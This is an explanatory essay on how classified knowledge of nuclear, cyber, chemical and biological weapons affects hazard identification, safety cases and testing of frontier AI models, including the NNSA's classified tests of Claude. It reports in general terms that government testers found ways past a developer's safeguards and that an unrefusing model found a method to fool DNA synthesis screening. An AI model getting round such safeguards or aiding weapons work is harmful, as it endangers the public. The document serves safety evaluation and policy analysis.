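# Using classified threat knowledge to identify the hazards of AI models

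## What is hazard identification for AI, and what makes knowledge classified?

Hazard identification is the systematic search for ways in which a technology could contribute to serious harm. It comes before any estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and AI developers and governments now do something similar for large AI models. Much of that work looks for ways a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with attacks on computer systems.

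To identify hazards well, an analyst has to know how real weapons programmes and cyber attacks succeed or fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that chemical and biological risks from AI are hard to assess partly because key evidence is often classified.

### Hazards, safety cases and completeness

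"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in everyday speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For an AI model, a hazard is a way the model could contribute to serious harm, such as by supplying a missing step in building a weapon.

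The difference between hazard and risk has a practical consequence. In the simplest arithmetic, an analyst multiplies probability by severity for each hazard on the list and adds up the results:

total risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

A hazard that nobody listed is a missing term in this sum. More careful measurement of the other terms will never reveal it.

Developers can present the results of such work in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount, and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is to show that the system is safe enough, and showing that the developer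 followed a procedure does not meet it. The argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the evidence supports the individual claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. One common form for AI is the inability case, in which a developer argues that a model cannot do the dangerous thing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats good inability cases on cyber misuse as a near-term priority.

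Every safety case also claims, often implicitly, that the search for hazards missed nothing important. This is hard to support, because the evidence would have to concern things that nobody thought of. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how the leading AI companies say they look for hazards and found expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain that the list has no significant gaps. That seems right, but a systematic method can only organise what its users know. If none of them knows that a certain route to a weapon works, they may well produce a traceable list that omits it.

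One assumption about the attacker can change what testers look for in a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to allow a model's deployment and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the sites. Because insiders know the target, testers leave out the model's skill at researching a target from outside and concentrate on whether it can help someone move from machine to machine inside the network.

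Suppose the model fails those tests, so the safety case looks sound, with accurate results and valid reasoning. An outsider could still use the model to study the target and find a way in, then do the rest with tools bought from criminals. The test results would still be correct, but the conclusion that the model is safe to deploy would be false. Gekker and colleagues are open that they considered only insiders as an illustration, and they concede that nobody can usually define all threat models beforehand. They propose to keep revising the list of threat models, which helps only if someone notices that one is missing.

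### From threat model to threshold

The same example can show how testers turn a worry about misuse into a number they can report. Gekker and colleagues start with the decision the test will inform, since a release decision may need a different test from an access rule. They then work through the threat model, risk scenario, capability and threshold. Secret knowledge could change the answer at nearly every step.

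A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. A risk scenario adds a type of target and a time frame. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to cause harm and what they have already tried, and test designers choose participants based on assumptions about this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test "uplift", which is what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. One part of the framework excludes people with no technical training, who could not act on the model's instructions, and people of medium or high skill, who could plan an attack anyway. For nuclear weapons, it drops the minimum level of education, on the grounds that introductory physics courses teach little about weapons design and that the main danger is the illicit acquisition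 and smuggling of fissile material.

These are factual claims about how attacks happen, and an analyst with access to intelligence on real smuggling attempts might confirm or dispute them. Excluding skilled people is the more doubtful choice, because a study without experts cannot detect whether AI makes experts more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mostly have that effect or mostly help novices.

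Testers next choose which capability to measure. Gekker and colleagues advise them to look for bottlenecks that hold attackers back, the hardest parts of the work, or anything that would let an attacker operate at much larger scale. Secret knowledge probably matters most in this choice. Open literature may suggest that one step is the hardest, while officials who have studied failed weapons programmes know that a different step caused the trouble. Testers who rely on the open literature would then measure the wrong capability, even if their tests were accurate.

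A test can only approximate the real threat. The chemical weapons test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions from a public set, and the report acknowledges that these measure knowledge relevant to chemical threats, not the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. Cyber tests have the same weakness. Many of them come from "capture the flag" contests, in which the player searches for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards), the player has a single well-defined task and a hint, and knows that a vulnerability exists, whereas a real attacker has to chain several vulnerabilities together over a long period while evading defences. People who have run or investigated real operations are best placed to judge which of these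 differences matter.

The last step is to set the threshold, the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on it before the test, so that nobody argues afterwards about what the result means. One way to set it is to compare the capability with what attackers can already do. In their infrastructure example, a possible threshold is malicious code that standard security products would probably fail to detect from inside the network. But intelligence agencies tend to keep secret what they know about the tools of hostile states and criminal groups. That knowledge can raise or lower the threshold. A model with a high score may add little danger if attackers have had equivalent tools for years, while a mediocre score may be alarming if attackers have been held back by one missing component.

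OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that the company used no US classified information or Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons design), and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. Its nuclear evidence came from two sets of multiple-choice questions written by a single nuclear engineer at MIT, with 222 questions on general nuclear engineering and 87 that required expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy's involvement. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* similarly acknowledges that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes this risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

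OpenAI also pointed out that fissile material and enrichment plants are expensive, hard to conceal and tightly controlled, which any reader can check. An outsider could accept that part of the argument and remain unsure about the parts that depended on secrets.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

Classified information is material that a government restricts by law because its release would damage national security. In the United States, Congress has legislated on some aspects of classification, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The main text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees it.

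Under the order, only an authorised official can make the initial decision to classify information, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably cause. The information must also fall within a fixed list of categories, including weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Anyone listing the hazards of an AI model would want to read most of the information in those categories.

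Classified information has three levels. It is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Officials normally set a declassification date no more than 25 years ahead, but key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from that limit. Restricted Data follows separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

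To see classified information, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. People outside government often overlook the last requirement. A clearance makes someone eligible in general, but need to know is a separate decision, made within the executive branch, that the person requires specific information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. A Top Secret clearance for work on nerve agents does not entitle a chemist to read files on foreign malware. A cleared researcher who wants to check a company's safety case has no claim to the classified evidence until an agency makes that review part of its own work, so the government in effect chooses who may review its secrets.

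Items that are each unclassified may become classified as a compilation if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not. This rule is especially relevant to AI because language models are good at combining scattered public facts. The order covers only information the government owns or controls, so a dangerous answer from a private company's model does not become classified under it just because it is dangerous, though the same answer might if it were in a government tester's notes.

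The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide errors, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and it encourages people who legitimately hold the information to challenge doubtful decisions. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard when they can only guess that it exists.

### Restricted, but not classified

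Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, falls between classified and public information. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), a regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines it as unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An agency can share CUI with a company, preferably under a written agreement, and the clearance rules for classified information do not apply.

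The CUI rules do not cover a company's own secrets, meaning information that it holds in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor arose from work on the government's behalf. Training methods and unpublished test questions are typical trade secrets of an AI developer, which may share them with anyone it chooses. This matters to anyone reading a safety case with missing evidence, because the developer could choose to release a trade secret but cannot release classified evidence, which it may never have seen.

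Researchers also withhold dangerous material when no law requires them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers of biological AI tools have left pathogen data out of their training sets or restricted access to high-risk tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some results of chemical and biological tests are not published because they are sensitive. Such restraint is easy to undo. Users later trained some models further, for beneficial purposes, on the dangerous viral sequences that the developers had left out.

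### Who is supposed to be convinced?

Secret sources can improve a hazard list, but each one reduces the number of people who can check the list, and a safety case persuades only people who can examine it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The objection is a strong one, but full publication is not the solution, because an exact account of how a model could help build a weapon would be useful to someone who wanted to build one. How far a reviewer can work with evidence that stays secret depends largely on who the reviewer is.

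The developer's own staff know the model best and usually decide whether to release it. But they have a commercial interest in a favourable answer, and those without clearances cannot read the classified part of the case against the model. A regulator may have cleared staff and no such interest. But Feakins and colleagues point out that it is unsettled who decides which hazards belong in the safety cases a regulator evaluates. If the regulator takes the hazards from a classified list, the developer may have to address hazards it cannot read about. A cleared outsider, such as a retired weapons scientist, could in principle examine both the developer's evidence and the classified material, but only with the agency's consent and under a nondisclosure agreement that limits what they can tell others.

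Legislators write the laws and approve the budgets, and some receive classified briefings that they cannot freely repeat to voters. They can still criticize policy in public. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the US administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the administration worked with companies on secret safety measures. Foreign governments also have a stake, because their citizens use the same models and would suffer from the same attacks. American agencies may share classified information with these governments when a statute, an order, the president or the agency that produced the information allows it. When a foreign government shares information with the United States, Executive Order 13526 presumes that any leak of it causes damage, so a British finding does not become easier to publish once it reaches Washington.

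The public has the least access. A voluntary US framework for evaluating AI models met its deadline of August 1, 2026, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

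## What do cleared government experts know that AI developers do not?

How much outsiders miss by not seeing secret evidence depends on the kind of attack. Most of the decisive detail in nuclear weapons design is secret by law, while most of it in biology is in journals that anyone can read. Cyber attacks fall somewhere in between, and AI models have begun to find on their own some of what only intelligence agencies used to know in that field.

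### Nuclear weapons and the "born secret" doctrine

The US Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1946 and the present one in 1954. The definition applies regardless of who produced or owns the data. A new idea for a warhead is Restricted Data, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, from the moment someone has it, whereas a diplomatic cable becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

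The Department of Energy administers the category. The people who know most of its contents work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, and at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Britain has its own weapons scientists, and a 1958 treaty lets the two countries share design information. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on AI, has no nuclear weapons laboratory to consult, and France is the only member state that has one.

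The secrecy is this strict because bomb designs do not go out of date. A design that worked in 1945 would still work. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need no comparable design, so the sensitive facts about them are mostly where the material is and how well its owners guard it.

The best-known court test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had interviewed scientists, toured weapons plants and read public documents to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent the Department of Energy material to check for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

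Judge Robert Warren did so in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a manual for building a bomb and that at least some of the information was already public. But he thought it combined concepts that nobody had published together, and that it might help a medium-sized nation get a hydrogen bomb sooner. AI testers would now call such help "uplift". Some of the government's evidence was itself secret, and the magazine's lawyers, who had clearances, could not discuss it with their clients.

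The case collapsed within months. A researcher for the defence found similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, in a weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. The appeal court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

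The Department of Energy has since applied it to private research. In 2001 the department declared that some information about SILEX, an Australian company's laser method of enriching uranium, was Restricted Data.

### What the doctrine means for a private test team

Suppose a company's testers ask a model for help with warhead design, and the model combines public papers into a correct answer that nobody has published. Under the Act's definition, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it, and it is now in the logs of a commercial computer system that is not approved to hold it.

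Getting such an answer by accident is probably not a crime. The Act's main penalties are for people who pass on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help another nation, or with reason to believe that doing so will have that effect. But testing normally involves passing information on, because testers send answers to graders, graders compare notes, and the company publishes a summary.

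The team would also struggle to find out whether it had a problem, because its members cannot tell a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one without access to real designs. Asking a weapons scientist informally would not help, because the Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public. Confirming it would reveal which of several published versions was right.

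A cautious company lawyer would presumably tell testers to ask only questions with textbook answers. That keeps the company out of trouble but leaves the most worrying part of the hazard unexamined. The obvious solution is to work with the government. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how the company did this by partnering with the NNSA to assess its models.

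### What developers publish about nuclear testing

In December 2024, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card for its o1 model that it could not assess some steps of weapons development without classified information. It later made the same statement about GPT-4.5.

In an earlier framework, OpenAI tracked nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological threats in a single category. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept tracking chemical and biological risk but moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of "Research Categories", for which the company promises to develop threat models and better measurements.

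OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not explain which of these criteria nuclear weapons fail to meet. Measurability is the most likely, because it requires a test that closely reflects the real danger, and OpenAI had already conceded that it could not assess every step. Novelty is another possibility, since a chatbot does not make plutonium easier to get, but severity can hardly be the reason. If a model turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

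As a result of the change, the opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives no nuclear rating. It rates the models High for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, includes nuclear risk as part of CBRN.

Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which were released in September, sets out two weapons threat models. Both cover chemical and biological weapons, and the table of contents has no nuclear section. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four catastrophic risks, none of them nuclear.

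Someone may still have tested for nuclear risk. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions in a sentence that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model on CBRN and other risks, and that the company took the results into account. But that sentence does not identify the agencies, their findings or the weight Anthropic gave them.

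Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse under a single heading, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "nuclear information risks" within the CBRN domain. A combined category keeps nuclear risk in the assessment, but a combined verdict could rest largely on biology, where tests are easier to build. AI companies are also working together on nuclear risk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared threat models and evaluations, and the concerns it covers include attacks on sites that process nuclear or radiological materials.

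Government users may also know things about the models that developers do not. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, runs on secret and top-secret government clouds, and every user must have at least a Secret clearance. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not monitor their use of Claude Gov and that Claude Gov's capabilities were "presumably similar" to those of the ordinary models.

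### Software flaws, foreign hackers and codes

A software flaw is most useful to a spy while the software's maker is unaware of it, so intelligence agencies keep secret some of the flaws they find. In the United States, a committee of agencies decides case by case whether to tell the maker. The White House published the rules of this Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described a similar process in 2018, but the withheld flaws remain secret. In 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not give the total number of flaws or rule out having used the disclosed ones first.

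The remaining flaws can matter a great deal. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within weeks, criminals or state hackers had built it into WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

Agencies also watch attackers. They may know which networks a foreign service has entered, how it got in and what stopped it elsewhere. Some of this eventually becomes public. In February 2024, US agencies warned that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers relied heavily on ordinary administrative tools already on their victims' systems and hardly needed malware. Someone designing an AI test without that knowledge might well have measured how well a model writes malware.

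The agencies' lead in code-breaking is harder to estimate. In the 1970s IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, that academic researchers published only around 1990. GCHQ mathematicians had worked out public-key encryption, the basis of secure communication on the internet, by the mid-1970s, and the British government kept their work secret until 1997. Academic cryptography has grown a great deal since then, so leads of that length seem less likely now, but nobody outside the agencies can check. A developer whose model finds a weakness in a cipher cannot know whether the NSA found it years ago.

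By contrast, AI developers are catching up with government experts on software flaws. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so it offered the model only to a limited number of partners for defensive work. A private company can now build a stock of secret flaws that once only an intelligence agency could have built. But the company still does not know which of those flaws foreign intelligence services are already using, or which its own government has chosen to keep secret.

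Developers also know little about some of the targets that matter most. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

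A company can test a model against a well-protected browser, as Anthropic does with Firefox. But the operators of a particular power grid or military network, and a few government agencies, know how well it would withstand an attack, and they have good reason not to publish this. A model's ability to break into widely used software is still strong evidence of danger, since many of those networks run the same software.

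### Chemistry and biology

Governments have three main kinds of secret knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. The first comes from past state programmes. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union ran a large one for years after signing the treaty that banned it. Records of such work can show which methods of production and dispersal failed, details that are often missing from the open literature. The second is intelligence on groups and states that want these weapons now. The third is defensive research. The US National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, for example, studies how dangerous particular agents would be in an attack, and some of its work is classified.

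Secret knowledge can directly change a list of hazards. Western governments had known about the Soviet nerve agents called Novichok since the 1990s, but these agents did not appear on the international lists of controlled chemicals until after the 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England.

Most of the underlying science is nevertheless public. Unlike some nuclear information, no biological information is automatically secret by law from the moment it is created. A directive that President Ronald Reagan signed in 1985 tells US agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security requires control.

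In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made the H5N1 flu virus spread between ferrets. It later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The board could only make recommendations, but if the work had concerned nuclear warheads, the details would have been classified as Restricted Data as soon as the teams worked them out.

A biology team can therefore publish far more about its tests. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, described its tests of OpenAI's model in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions and suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

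The model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and on three of them it also beat every model SecureBio had tested before. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than its predecessor. It also did well on practical computer work. For example, when it rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, it recovered 82 per cent of the original performance on average.

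The most worrying result came from a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. SecureBio asked it to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. In most attempts it found a known method that fooled a commercial screening algorithm, although SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. The version intended for release refused the task. But after release, with its safeguards on, the model refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology questions in another SecureBio test, while the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent.

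Publishing all this lets other people disagree with it. Anthropic uses a SecureBio test on the same subject, evading DNA screening, but plans to drop it, objecting that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. Readers can weigh this serious criticism against SecureBio's results. Outsiders can't have a comparable public argument about nuclear tests, because they would need classified knowledge to recognize a correct answer.

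Open biology tests can show that a model knows rare facts, but it may take someone with access to the relevant intelligence to know whether a particular group lacks those facts or has been stuck for years on something else.

### How much of the danger depends on secrets?

Some experts doubt that secrets matter much. In an October 2025 article on the NNSA's work with Anthropic, WIRED pointed out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its bomb without a chatbot's help. If states can build a bomb with old physics, and a lack of fissile material stops everyone else, a model that provides slightly more information about warheads may not change much.

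Good historical evidence supports part of this view. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Even then, secrecy did not keep the basic design out of reach of competent people.

But when the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and weapons scientists sent back the results it would have produced. A real group without a testing programme would have nobody to ask. A sufficiently good AI model might fill that role, and people who have seen real test data are best able to judge whether its answers are right. The laboratory also classified what the physicists wrote, although they had started from public sources.

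Classified knowledge helps testers even when the science is old. Public accounts of nuclear weapons contradict one another, and a cleared expert can tell which details matter and which are harmless mistakes. Such an expert may also know why real programmes stalled. A tester without this knowledge may be alarmed when a model produces an impressive passage on physics that any graduate student could write, but miss a dull remark about manufacturing that would save a weapons programme two years.

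Some of what experts know is not written down, even in classified documents. After interviewing weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing a bomb depends heavily on judgement acquired by doing it. The US government had a similar problem when it tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. The new batches failed until engineers discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The original makers had not known this, so it was missing from their records, and training a language model on all of those records would not have revealed it.

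Rare skill may matter more than secrets in biology as well. Anthropic sets its higher chemical and biological threshold at the point where a model could replace scarce human experts. The company considers the shortage of these experts the main barrier to new weapons today. Many of them publish their work and have no clearance. If Anthropic is right about the barrier, a developer can learn a lot by hiring them.

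Experts' judgements still differ. Anthropic described three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A clearance would not necessarily have resolved that disagreement, though data from real programmes might have.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised another doubt in the WIRED article. If a model never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a clean test result may show only that it lacked the data, not that the testers asked the right questions. She is right that a clean result does not prove the test was thorough. But such a model may still need expert testing, because the Livermore experiment and the *Progressive* case both suggest that people can assemble sensitive conclusions from public facts, and a model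 might do the same.

Officials also have reasons to overstate the value of their secrets. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA's Wendin Smith described the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated" for this kind of testing, but she was speaking for the agency that does it. In 1979 the government warned of grave harm from Morland's article, and no country is publicly known to have used it to build a hydrogen bomb. Outsiders find such claims hard to judge because an intelligence agency might know otherwise.

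Secrets seem to matter more for judging a model than for building a weapon. Someone who wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material far more than a classified report, but a tester may need that report to judge whether a model's answer brings the person closer to a bomb. The table roughly ranks the domains on this basis, starting with those that depend most on secrets.

| Domain | What is secret | Who holds it | What developers can test without it | Dependence on secrets |
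|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Designs, test data, manufacturing details, reasons that foreign programmes stalled | Department of Energy, NNSA and its laboratories, intelligence agencies | General physics and nuclear engineering | High |
| Code-breaking | Unpublished methods of attack, and which systems agencies can read | NSA, GCHQ and their foreign counterparts | Attacks on published ciphers | Probably high, but hard to judge from outside |
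| Cyber attacks | Undisclosed flaws, foreign operations, weaknesses of particular networks | Intelligence agencies, network operators | Finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software | Medium, and falling as models find flaws themselves |
| Radiological weapons | Location and protection of radioactive material | Regulators, site operators, police | General knowledge of radioactive materials | Medium |
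| Chemical weapons | Records of state programmes, some agents, intelligence on groups | Defence laboratories, intelligence agencies | Most of the chemistry | Low to medium |
| Biological weapons | Records of state programmes, some defensive research, intelligence on groups | Defence laboratories, intelligence agencies | Most of the biology, including laboratory knowledge and DNA screening | Low for the science, higher for who is trying and what stops them |

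## How are AI models tested by people who hold classified knowledge?

A weapons scientist who wants to know whether an AI model could help design a warhead cannot just ask the public chatbot, because the question may be classified and people without clearances could read it on the developer's servers. Companies are also reluctant to put copies of a model on computers they do not control, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards.

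Governments and companies have found four ways to test AI models using classified knowledge. They can move the model onto classified computers, let government staff test it over an ordinary connection, get security clearances for the developer's employees, or ask experts with clearances to help write tests that contain no secrets. The choice determines who sees the questions, the answers and the conclusions. It also affects whether testers can discover new hazards or only measure the ones they already know about.

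### Four ways to test

Moving the model gives the government the most freedom. Cleared experts can use real design data and intelligence to write their questions and judge the answers. The developer does not see the questions or the model's replies, and learns only what the agency agrees to release. The developer's engineers cannot help the testers draw out the model's full capabilities unless they also have clearances.

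The computers used for testing must also be approved to handle the secrets involved. The NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services, the first with enterprise authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data. The system will first host work for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science, not hazard testing. But testers could in principle ask a model installed there real weapon-design questions.

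Testing over an ordinary connection is quicker and usually gives the testers a newer model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such testing by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents for the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and live scores from the programs that flag harmful conversations. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

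The testers found several general methods of getting past the safeguards, and one led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards' basic structure. These findings are valuable, but they concern how well the company blocks hazards it has already identified. Anthropic also credits the two institutes with pointing out where its threat models might need more evidence, which is closer to identifying hazards.

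The weakness of this design is that a developer can normally record every question. Testers therefore have to leave out anything secret, and even a series of harmless questions may reveal which step of an attack worries the government most. A developer can promise not to keep records, but testers cannot verify this without special hardware. A cleared tester who reads the developer's list of prohibited requests might also notice that an important topic is missing but be unable to say so without disclosing a secret.

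A developer's employee who gets a security clearance can know both how the model works and how real attacks work. Such a person could suggest hazards that neither a weapons scientist nor an AI engineer would think of alone. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) provides for cleared engineers to help the department use OpenAI's models on classified systems, with cleared safety researchers also involved. Their job is to support and supervise military use, but a hazard search could be staffed in the same way. Hazard testers would usually want a version of the model without safeguards, which OpenAI refused to supply to the department.

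An employee with a security clearance who learns of a hazard cannot explain it to uncleared colleagues, even though they may be the ones able to fix it. The United States also normally grants clearances only to its citizens, and much of the AI industry's talent comes from abroad.

Finally, cleared experts can help write unclassified tests. The developer can run these as often as it likes, compare one model with the next and publish the scores. The experts do most of the new thinking about hazards while writing a test, and afterwards the test measures only what they chose to include. They must also leave out some of the details that made their advice useful, so a test may cover the general area of a real bottleneck but not the bottleneck itself.

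| Design | Who can use the model in the test | Who sees the questions and answers | Who sees the conclusions | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model moved to classified computers | Cleared testers | Cleared testers | Cleared officials, and the developer in edited form | Finding new hazards, and measuring those that depend on secrets |
| Ordinary connection | Government testers | Government testers, and the developer if it keeps records | The government and usually the developer | Testing safeguards and measuring known hazards |
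| Developer's staff obtain clearances | Cleared staff and officials | Cleared staff and officials | Cleared staff, and their colleagues in edited form | Finding hazards that require knowledge of both the model and the threat |
| Cleared experts help write unclassified tests | The developer and anyone it allows | The developer and the test's authors | Anyone the developer tells | Repeated measurement of known hazards |

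### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-documented case of moving a model into a classified environment is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024. The NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model had been used in one before. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

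Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet to the public in March 2024, a month before the tests began, so the first round of testing could not have delayed its release. At most, the results could have led Anthropic to add safeguards or restrict the model. The NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, and the pilot programme ran until February 2025.

Anthropic announced the work in November 2024 but did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity. It planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and others so that they could run their own tests. The company's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 indicates that the NNSA continued its evaluations and that Anthropic ran no tests for nuclear risks itself. The NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic had not seen most of the evidence, and the system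 card included no nuclear results.

After about a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, edited so that uncleared staff could read it, which the company used to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic says the red teaming informed the list. This is the best public evidence that the testing helped to identify hazards as well as measure them, but it is weak because outsiders cannot tell which indicators came from testing Claude and which the NNSA could have written before it saw a model.

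When Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025, it listed the classifier and the introduction of Claude at the Livermore laboratory among its past projects with the Department of Energy. Two months later, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk".

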